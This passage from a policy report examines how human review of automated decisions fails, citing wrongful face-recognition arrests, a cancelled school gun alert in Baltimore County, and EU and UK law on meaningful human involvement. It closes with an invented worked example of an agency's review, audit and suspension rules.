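Evidence unrelated to facial resemblance is more useful for checking a face match, and police often had some available. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In the case of Nijeer Parks, New Jersey police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Under a settlement with another man they had wrongly arrested, Detroit police no longer let officers seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

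US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. According to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026), she spent six months in jail after AI software linked her to a series of bank frauds that she says she did not commit. The charges were dismissed, but prosecutors can bring them again, according to Biometric Update. Lipps sued in September 2026, and the city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

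Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit alleges that a detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud without adequately verifying his identity, even though the city's police policy treated face matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The quotation comes from ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. The ruling does not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

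In England, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away after a facial recognition error, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. They took him into custody even though he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. His photograph was in the police database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest in 2021, and the database now has a second photograph of him. People who are wrongly arrested remain exposed to further false matches if police keep their photographs.

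### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn confronted a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, a system that searches school camera footage for guns, had flagged him, but human reviewers had already dismissed the flag.

The procedure was sound on paper. Omnilert sends each alert to trained safety staff at the school district, who either validate it and notify the police or cancel it. Other staff receive the alerts for information only. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

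| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police safety facilitator review and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The alert was cancelled 11 minutes before the principal's report and 17 minutes before the police arrived, according to the Baltimore Banner's account of findings by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation arrived as a separate text, and the inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

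Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The person who called the precinct did not know about the cancellation, even though a police employee had taken part in it. Under the protocol, administrators were to raise concerns with the district's safety staff, but the inspector general could not confirm who had attended training on the system because there were no attendance records.

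The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The district could also make the original link display "cancelled", so that nobody can open the image without seeing the decision. It could instead wait to send information-only alerts until safety staff have validated them. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so the principal would have received almost none of the others. But if each review took two minutes, staff inside the building would learn of a real gun two minutes later, which may be too long. Displaying the cancellation on the original link avoids that delay.

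### Roadside cameras that passed their checks

Unlike the other cases, Queensland's camera system has several people review every flag before the state issues a fine. In 2024, reviewers reduced 2.7 million flagged assessments to 114,000 fines. The system's weakness is how the state measures the result.

The Queensland Audit Office reports that the transport department checks weekly that the model's results are consistent with human assessments. This check can reveal that the model is getting worse, but not that the model and the reviewers are making the same mistake. The audit report does not include the number of fines the state later withdrew. The auditors found that the department had not completed a full ethical risk assessment, so it did not know whether it had identified every ethical risk.

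The state could measure the accuracy of its fines by asking someone with the uncropped pictures and the exemption records to re-examine 300 fines chosen at random. If all 300 were correct, the state could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its fines were wrong. Checking only the photographs would miss errors like the English motorway cameras' outdated speed limits.

### Which link broke

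The cases can be grouped by the point at which review failed:

| Failure | Cases | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| No human review before the consequence | MiDAS findings by computer alone | A person who had to establish intent first |
| The most useful check came after the consequence | Child benefit | Payroll records and the claimant's reply before the suspension |
| The reviewer relied on the same misleading evidence | MiDAS cases with an investigator, face comparisons, English speed cameras | Weekly wages, an alibi, the log of speed limits |
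| Too little time or too few skilled staff | Child benefit | A smaller number of enquiries |
| A correct decision did not reach the person acting | Baltimore County | A cancellation shown on the alert itself |

A case can belong in more than one row. HMRC postponed the payroll check because it was short of skilled staff, so the two failures had a single cause.

Adding reviewers would have helped in only some of these cases. A second investigator who saw the same averaged wages would probably have agreed with the first, and a second detective comparing the same two faces might have been just as confident. In Baltimore County, three people had already reached the right decision, and a fourth reviewer would have changed nothing.

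Lack of time is the hardest of these failures to document. The official accounts don't record how long Michigan's investigators or the arresting detectives spent on a case. In the child benefit rollout, new enquiries rose from 219 in the first week to 5,240 in one week of October, but the auditors describe a shortage of experienced staff, not a lack of time per case. Agencies could record how long each review takes and compare the error rates of quick and slow reviews on cases with known answers.

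Michigan's list of reasons for reversal is useful for deciding what to fix. For each overturned decision, an agency can record which fact overturned it, who could have obtained that fact, and whether they could have done so before the penalty. If most reversals happened because investigators averaged wages, forbidding them to use the average will help much more than training them to read files more carefully.

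## What the law asks of the human reviewer

HMRC's claim that its child benefit suspensions were not automated depends on what counts as a human decision. European and British law give people extra protection against decisions made without a person. Whether that protection applies depends on how much the person has to contribute, since a clerk who presses a button is involved but may not have decided anything.

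### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. The most useful exception for a public agency applies when a law authorises the automated decision and protects the person affected.

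The EU's highest court made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person at the end, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a bank had used the score when it refused the loan. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

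Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the ruling's main reasons. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and only the bank would be accountable for one.

A body that sends fraud scores to a benefits agency could be in SCHUFA's position. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the SCHUFA ruling as covering the whole process. On their reading, a decision can count as automated even if an official has full power to depart from the score, provided the score determines the outcome.

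An agency's override rate is therefore relevant but ambiguous evidence, because a low rate may mean either that reviewers are rubber-stamping the model's outputs or that the model is accurate. The sensitivity test that Lee and colleagues ran on admissions officers comes closer to measuring whether reviewers draw strongly on a score.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. A draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

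### Police and prosecutors

A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police and prosecutors when they process personal data to deal with crime. Its Article 11, reproduced in the UK legislation archive as *Automated individual decision-making* (2020), requires each member state to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Such decisions are allowed only if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

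The right to human review may come too late, because people can request it only once they know about the decision, and a review requested in custody helps much less than one before the arrest. Article 11 is stricter about sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify people. A solely automated decision may be based on a face match only if suitable measures protect the person's rights.

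The SCHUFA ruling interpreted the GDPR, but the two laws use similar wording. A defendant could therefore argue that a police score was itself the decision if officers almost always acted on it.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest ordinary rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for listed purposes in criminal proceedings, asylum and public services. A camera or satellite detector is not high-risk merely because its flags can lead to fines.

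The current text on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time an EU law has named a cognitive bias.

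Making people aware of automation bias does little to reduce it, as Skitka's experiment with students showed. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may only mention the bias in the instructions. They argue that this should not be enough, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective.

The provider also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the interface, but the agency sets the workload and trains the staff. Article 26 requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together to require the agency to address the causes it controls. Otherwise, a provider could deliver an excellent interface to an agency that gives its reviewers five seconds a case, and both could claim to have complied.

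Proving a breach would be difficult, because a reviewer who upholds one false flag may have trusted the machine too much or misread the picture. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the reviewer's working conditions, including the times recorded for each decision. A regulator could ask for the same records without waiting for a lawsuit.

People sometimes disagree about what the reviewer should have decided. In one example, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the provider's fairness test requires, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. The reviewer has to apply discrimination law, which does not necessarily use the provider's test.

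Article 14 warns against trusting a system too much but not against trusting it too little. Laux and Ruschemeier think this could encourage providers to design systems that people override too readily. A bail judge can detain someone by overriding a score, so overriding is not always the cautious choice for the person affected.

They also identify a gap in coverage. A provider can decide for itself that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for instance because it only checks assessments people have already made and is not meant to influence them without proper review. Article 14 would then not apply, even though officials might still change their answers to match the system's.

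### Dates for the AI Act

As of December 2026, agencies do not yet have to meet these oversight duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as biometrics and criminal proceedings | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
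| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. An agency that installs a listed system in November 2027 and does not change its design has until August 2030 to comply.

The same regulation relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people using AI on their behalf understood it well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The regulation also lets agencies with high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency might use this to check whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others.

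### Two people for a face match

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for one face among many. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule exists because a wrong match can do harm, according to the recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. One of the two people may be the person operating the system, and the system's logs may be enough to record both checks.

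Policing, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt from the rule, but only where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the uses in which a wrong match is most likely to lead to detention.

The requirement for separate checks is sensible, since two people who confer can talk each other into a mistake. But the Act does not require either reviewer to look at anything except the match, so the same lookalike may fool both.

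### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and its provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

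EU law bans solely automated decisions by default, but the UK now generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data remain more restricted. The police may base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or where the law requires or authorises the decision.

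Suppose an agency automatically fines everyone who scores above 0.95 and sends scores between 0.30 and 0.95 to a reviewer. A driver at 0.97 gets the safeguards for automated decisions, but a driver at 0.83 does not if the reviewer's involvement was meaningful. Other laws may still allow the second driver to appeal. An agency therefore has a reason to describe even a superficial review as meaningful, to avoid having to provide the safeguards.

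The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is looser. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. On that wording, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an official could have intervened but never did.

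Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. They could use this power to require more of reviewers or to approve weak review.

### What the regulator expects

The most detailed account of the UK test is draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) counts fines, penalties, tax bills and benefit refusals as decisions with legal effects. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should

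- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this in every case before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how. Spot checks do not meet this requirement, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If an agency issues 100,000 automatic fines and checks 1,000 at random, the other 99,000 remain solely automated. The sample is still useful for estimating how often the fines are wrong.

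Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement either. The ICO distinguishes a system that evaluates someone from one that applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. Choosing a threshold of 0.95 for fines would probably not turn a model into a simple rule, because the model still evaluates whether the passenger is wearing a seat belt.

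Under these criteria, HMRC's manual suspensions would not automatically count as human decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people may rubber-stamp a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise.

The draft is weakest on time and information. It sets no minimum time for a case, and its last criterion concerns the data behind the decision. Michigan's investigators could have met that criterion by carefully reading the same averaged wages that caused the computer's errors. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager reviews data from a clocking-in system and then warns an employee for lateness. The ICO treats this review as meaningful without asking whether the manager checked that the clock was right or that the employee had no good excuse.

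Organisations apply the idea unevenly, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026). The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In November the Commission still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so the final criteria may differ.

### Corroboration in the United States

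The American limits on face matches described earlier, in Detroit's settlement and the Florence ruling, concern the evidence more than the reviewer. A detective could meet all of the ICO's criteria and still violate these limits by relying only on the resemblance.

For face matches, the American approach is better suited to the known failures because it makes police look for evidence that the software did not supply. But many departments ignored their own policies, and the requirement is less useful if officers ignore it too. Some states also require an officer to approve camera fines, though the value of that approval depends on what the officer can see.

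### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Chen, argued that this kind of law assumes people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that they often can't. Such laws also do harm, because an agency can point to the reviewer to justify a flawed system that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

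Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The field evidence is more mixed than his criticism suggests. Child protection workers resisted some wrong scores, and French tax officials dismissed most of the falsely detected pools before anyone received a letter. But this variation strengthens the case for his remedy, because an agency can't assume that its own reviewers will do as well.

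Evidence of human oversight would be harder to supply for some tasks than for others. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has the authority to override the system, but not that they notice its mistakes.

An agency could test its reviewers of seatbelt pictures with a small trial. If they caught all 29 false flags in a random sample of realistic test pictures, that would be good evidence that they catch more than 90% of false flags, because reviewers who caught exactly 90% would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29. Benefit fraud is harder to test because someone has to build convincing files. Testing is also hard for some decisions, such as bail, because nobody may know the right answer.

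Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that such testing could become the gold standard for automation bias, but doubt that European lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system. Requiring it only for systems that can stop someone's income or lead to an arrest would cost less and cover the worst harms.

### Who takes the blame

If an agency keeps a reviewer mainly for appearances, that person may take the blame when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The lawsuits over face matches in Fargo and Florence both accuse a detective, although the software and department practices also contributed to the arrests.

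It is fair to blame a detective who had time to check an alibi and chose not to, but much less fair to blame a reviewer for missing a seatbelt exemption when the agency gave them a cropped picture and no access to the register. The records that the ICO recommends could help distinguish these cases, especially if they show what the reviewer saw and how long they had.

European law places most of the formal responsibility on organisations. The AI Act's oversight duties fall on the provider and the agency, not on the individual reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that under the GDPR, the agency that uses a system is responsible for how it processes personal data, and the supplier usually shares that responsibility only if a contract requires it. This makes it harder for the agency to treat a wrongful penalty as one employee's mistake, though a manager can still discipline a reviewer.

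### A person who answers and listens

Defenders of human review can accept much of Green's criticism and still want an official to make the decision. Someone who is fined can ask that official for reasons, which a court can then question. An official can also consider circumstances that nobody anticipated when the system was designed. A reviewer can provide these benefits without being more accurate than the model, but must understand the case and have the power to change the result.

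The right to be heard is also useful in practice, because the person affected often knows the missing fact, as Michigan's agency found when it contacted claimants.

The timing of that hearing matters as much as the right to it. The UK safeguards let people comment on and contest an automated decision, but the Act does not say they must be able to do so before the decision takes effect. An agency could stop a payment first and invite objections afterwards, as HMRC did. Hearing an appeal after a parking fine is issued does little harm, provided nobody has to pay in the meantime. But a hearing after an arrest, or after a family has lost its main income, comes too late to prevent much of the harm.

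## A deferral policy worked through step by step

This example uses an invented environmental agency that searches for illegal waste dumps. The figures are also invented, but several of the agency's rules are based on real rules. Each month, its model screens 100,000 satellite images, each of a different site, and flags 2,000. The agency's reviewers have 400 hours a month and need 20 minutes a case, so they can check 1,200 flags. The agency needs rules for those reviews, for the 800 flags left unchecked, and for finding out whether the procedure works.

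### Ranking the consequences

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal decisions into four levels by impact, from Level I, where effects are reversible and brief, to Level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. A system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

Canadian departments find a project's level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk. The tool gives the whole project one level, but the waste agency should rank each consequence separately, because the same flag can lead to a letter or a prosecution. The agency should also reverse the tool's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown. If it doesn't know whether it can undo a harm, it should assume that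 it can't.

| Consequence | Harm if the flag is wrong | Can the agency undo it? | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory letter | Worry, wasted time | Mostly | Nothing |
| Inspection | Half a day, a visit the neighbours notice | Partly | A reviewer's agreement |
| £500 fine | Lost money | Yes, with a refund | A reviewer's finding of a violation |
| Order to stop using the site | Lost income and customers | Rarely in full | A finding, plus the owner's reply or an inspection |
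| Prosecution | Legal costs, lost reputation | No | An inspection and separate findings by two people |

The fine would probably belong at Level II, where the Canadian rules let a system decide alone. The waste agency still requires a person to make the finding, because a satellite image cannot show whether the owner has a permit. In the Wisconsin trial, most of the confirmed manure was lawful, which is good evidence for this choice. Requiring two people before a prosecution is a judgement call that goes beyond the legal minimum in most places.

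### Setting the thresholds

Before it fines anyone, the agency checks whether 200 randomly chosen flags in each of three score bands are correct. It can do this while issuing only warnings. The Maryland General Assembly's *Speed Monitoring Systems Reform Act of 2014* bars fines at a new speed camera location until at least 15 days after the warning signs go up. That pause is for drivers' benefit, but a similar one would give an agency time to calibrate its model locally.

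| Model's score | Flags a month | Share that are violations | Violations a month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90–1.00 | 500 | 80% | 400 |
| 0.75–0.90 | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| 0.60–0.75 | 800 | 40% | 320 |

The model is overconfident in every band, so the agency uses the measured shares instead of the model's scores. The shares are accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

As in the earlier three-zone example, a wrongful fine counts 10, a missed violation 1 and a review 0.2. Twenty minutes is long enough to consult records, so suppose that reviewers wrongly confirm only 2% of innocent cases and miss 10% of violations. For a flag with probability p of being a violation, the expected loss is p if the agency dismisses it and 10 × 0.02(1 − p) + 0.10p if someone reviews it. A review therefore reduces the loss by

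p − (0.2 − 0.1p) = 1.1p − 0.2.

The figure is 0.68 in the top band, 0.46 in the middle and 0.24 in the bottom. All three exceed the 0.2 assigned to a review, so the agency would review every flag if it had enough staff. With capacity for only 1,200 reviews, it reviews the top two bands. The policy has no upper threshold because the agency has ruled out automatic fines, so even the flags most likely to be correct go to a reviewer.

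Some sites should take priority for review. If a missed dump beside a drinking-water intake counts 5 instead of 1, reviewing a flag there that has a 40% chance of being right reduces the loss by 1.68, more than reviewing any ordinary flag. The agency therefore reviews these flags first, whatever their score, which pushes a few flags from the bottom of the middle band out of the review queue.

The agency can measure the shares in the table and its reviewers' error rates. The weights of 10, 5 and 0.2 are judgements, which elected officials or a public board should make openly.

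### The 800 flags nobody reviews

The bottom band contains 320 violations and 480 innocent owners. The rules for dealing with it produce very different errors:

| Rule | Innocent owners fined | Violations with no action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine automatically | 480 | 0 |
| Let the flags lapse | 0 | 320 |
| Keep them waiting | 0 | 320, unless a reviewer becomes free |
| Send only an advisory letter | 0 | 240, if a quarter of violators clean up |
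| Hire staff to review them | 10 | 32 |

Automatic fines would be better than letting cases lapse only if a wrongful fine were less than two-thirds as bad as a missed violation. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to review as few AI decisions as possible while limiting the share of all errors that escape review. Across the three bands, the model flags 860 innocent owners. If the agency fined the bottom band automatically, 480 of those errors, or 56%, would escape review.

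If flags waited instead of lapsing, which sounds fairer, the backlog would grow by 800 a month and reach 9,600 after a year, or eight months' work. If reviewers took the oldest flags first, they would spend much of their time on weak ones and correctly confirm about 616 violations a month, compared with 738 if they took the strongest first. But then they would never reach the bottom band, and its owners would remain under suspicion indefinitely. The number of flags varies, so the agency still keeps each one for 30 days in case reviewers have time to spare in a quiet week, then lets it lapse.

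A letter could recover some of the loss. Maryland's law lets agencies send speeding drivers a warning notice instead of a fine. The waste agency's letter would explain the rules and state that nobody has checked the image and that no reply is needed. If a quarter of the violators cleaned up, the letters would resolve 80 violations and bother 480 innocent owners. The letters would be worthwhile if a mistaken one did less than a sixth as much harm as a missed violation.

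The quarter is a guess, but the agency can test it. It could send letters to a random half of the owners whose flags lapse, then inspect sites in both halves a few months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 40% to 30%, it would need to inspect about 350 sites in each half.

Until it has that result, the agency lets the flags lapse and sends letters only as part of the trial. A lapsed flag must not count against the owner later, and the agency must not record the site as compliant, since nobody has checked it. A second flag the next month adds little evidence, since the model may be mistaking the same blue tarpaulin for waste. If the pile has grown, that is new evidence, and the agency moves the site up the queue.

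### What happens in a review

The review has four steps:

1. The reviewer sees the latest image, earlier images of the site and a map, but not the model's score. They record whether they see waste, see none or cannot tell.
2. The reviewer searches the permit register, the ownership records and the results of past inspections, even if the image looks obvious.
3. The software shows which part of the image the model marked, in case the reviewer overlooked it. The reviewer can change their first view but has to explain why.
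4. The reviewer answers three questions separately: whether there is waste, whether it is unlawful and whether this owner is responsible. The answer to each can be yes, no or undetermined.

The agency can issue a fine only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If an answer is undetermined, the agency can ask the owner or send an inspector, but it does not treat a missing answer as a yes.

Experiments support recording a view before seeing the model's answer, and the failures in Michigan and in the child benefit checks support consulting records that the model did not use. No experiment described so far has tested showing the marked area while hiding the score, so that part of the policy is a judgement. The agency could test it by hiding the marked area in a random half of cases with known answers.

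A signature alone is a poor record of a review. When Maryland's legislature considered tighter rules in 2014, state law already required an officer to sign a statement based on an inspection of the images. Critics still blamed wrongful fines on technical faults and insufficient review of the images, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2014). The waste agency's software therefore logs the reviewer's first view, their final answers, the records they opened, the time they took and the version of the model. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. The waste agency also asks for reasons for confirmations, so that agreeing with the model takes as much work as disagreeing.

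The decision then has to reach whoever acts on it, which didn't happen with the cancellation in Baltimore County. The waste agency keeps one live record for each case, and every link opens that record. The software that prints fines accepts only confirmed cases and rechecks their status just before printing. Inspectors and police hear about a flag only after a reviewer asks for their help.

### Auditing each group of cases

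On the agency's assumptions, reviewers confirm 746 flags a month, about 8 of them wrongly, and dismiss 454, including 82 real violations. The agency audits random samples to test these assumptions. The auditors cannot have taken part in the original decisions. The agency borrowed this rule from Maryland, where the official who handles complaints about a fine must not work for the camera contractor or have reviewed the fine before.

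**Confirmed cases.** Each year the auditors re-examine 300 penalties, with a site visit where the records leave doubt. If they find no errors, they can use the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the true error rate at about 3/n for n cases, or about 1% for 300 penalties. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If 1% of penalties were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The University of York's statistics notes use a stricter convention, which allows only a 2.5% chance of a sample with no errors and raises the limit to 1.2%. The waste agency should expect about three errors in its sample, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

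Agencies easily overlook wrongly dismissed cases because the people let off don't complain. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) found that city staff re-checked every case the camera contractor accepted but none that it rejected. The contractor rejected 36.6% of speeding events in 2022. Of 195 rejections the auditors examined, 12 were wrong and the contractor could not support another 11. It had rejected five garbage trucks under a rule for bus lanes and mistaken a postal vehicle for an emergency one. The city could not have found these errors because its contract did not give it access to the images, and the contractor deleted them after 45 days. The waste agency keeps the images of dismissed and lapsed flags for a year, in an archive that only auditors can open. If 54 of 300 sampled dismissals turn out to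 be violations, as the agency expects from its assumptions, the true share is probably between 14% and 23%.

The agency also checks 300 lapsed flags a year. Without these checks, it would have no current evidence that 40% of the flags in the bottom band are violations, rather than 20% or 60%.

**Unflagged images.** The rule of three gives much less reassurance here because the model leaves 98,000 images a month unflagged. Even if a random sample of 300 contained no violations, the model could be missing up to 980 a month, almost as many as it flags. To lower that limit to about 100 a month, the agency needs a sample of 3,000 with no violations. An auditor could look at each image for a minute, which takes 50 hours a year, and investigate only the doubtful ones. This would miss any waste that is not visible from above.

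The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful. Suppose the agency plants 100 realistic false flags among a year's cases and its reviewers catch 80. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 71% to 87%, far below the 98% the agency assumed. If the true rate is 80%, the reviewers wrongly confirm about 76 innocent cases a month, rather than the 8 expected at 98%.

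That result would change the policy. In the middle band, where 60% of flags are correct, reviewing a flag is better than dismissing it only if reviewers catch more than about 86% of false flags, even before counting the cost of the review. The top band is still worth reviewing. For the middle band, the agency could require a second reviewer, who has not seen the first one's answer, to agree before it issues a fine. If the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of false flags would get past both. But each flag would take about 1.6 reviews on average, so the agency could review only about 430 of the band's 700 flags and would have to let the rest lapse.

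The audits also serve as checks on each other. If reviewers really confirm 20% of false flags, a sample of 300 penalties should contain about 28 errors. If it contains only three, the planted flags were probably harder to recognize as false than the model's real mistakes.

The agency can also check its reviewers using ordinary case records, without planting anything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, recommends comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is known to be wrong. About 380 of the 1,200 reviewed flags are false. If reviewers dismissed only 120 flags, they must have upheld at least 260 false ones.

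Excluding site visits, these audits take about 380 hours a year, or 32 a month on top of the 400 for reviews.

### Why appeals understate error

Counting successful appeals would save those hours, but it can give a misleading error rate. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 fines, of which 100 are wrongful. If a fifth of the wrongly fined owners appeal and 80% of those win, the agency cancels 16 fines. If 18 of the other 900 owners also appeal and two win, the total rises to 18. The agency would then estimate an error rate of 1.8%, when the true rate is 10%. The success rate among appeals, 18 out of 38 or 47%, is far too high an estimate.

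Real appeals bodies report similar success rates. Nearly half the motorists who appealed to POPLA, a British appeals service for private parking charges, had the charge cancelled, according to its 2020 annual report. The parking company had already rejected an appeal from each of them. This shows that the companies' own reviews missed many good cases, but it is weak evidence about motorists who paid or gave up.

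People who are wrongly fined may not appeal because the fine is small, they lack documents or they do not know they can. *To Appeal or Not to Appeal*, Raine's study for the Traffic Penalty Tribunal of England and Wales, examined both people who had appealed and people who had not, and criticised the unclear letters councils sent when rejecting a motorist's first challenge. The ICO warns in *What is ADM?* (2026) that people in precarious financial situations and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. An agency that relied on appeals to find its mistakes could therefore have the least evidence about the people those mistakes hurt most.

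A successful appeal doesn't always mean the agency was wrong. A court may dismiss a fine because a witness did not attend, and under Maryland law officials may not treat a dismissal alone as proof of an error. Appeals can still warn of problems early and help explain them, but they can't replace a random sample.

An agency's own assurances about its error rate are not enough. Baltimore officials had claimed that only a quarter of 1% of the city's speed camera fines were wrong. Reason's *Baltimore Secret Audit Found Speed Camera Error Rate 40 Times Higher* reports that an audit the city commissioned but did not publish found an error rate of more than 10%. Techdirt's *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams Says Up To 70,000 Tickets* adds that the auditors considered another 26% questionable, in a year when the city issued about 700,000 fines. The Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports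 Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) called the audit inconclusive. Others could have judged for themselves if the city had published the sample and the method, as the waste agency does every year.

### When to suspend the system

Some public bodies can already penalise contractors for high error rates. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses contractors to find improper payments. CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017) requires these contractors to be right at least 95% of the time and to have fewer than 10% of their decisions overturned at the first level of appeal, excluding cases that depended on missing documents. A contractor that exceeds the appeal limit may have to request fewer records or stop certain reviews until it fixes the problem. In Maryland, a camera contractor owes damages for its errors if more than 5% of the cases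 it submits in a year are erroneous, and the local government can cancel the contract if errors exceed an agreed limit.

The 5% in Maryland applies to cases that the agency has yet to review. This is reasonable for a radar, but a model that searches for dumps will produce many more false flags, and 43% of this agency's flags are false. The agency therefore sets its limits on what happens after review:

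| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Eight or more wrongful penalties in the latest 300 audited | Stop all fines and orders |
| Fewer than 87 of 100 planted false flags caught | Require a second review in the middle band |
| New satellite, new version of the model or change in the law | Send advisory letters only, until the agency has recalibrated |
| Half the reviews take less than 10 minutes | Reduce the caseload and repeat the planted test |
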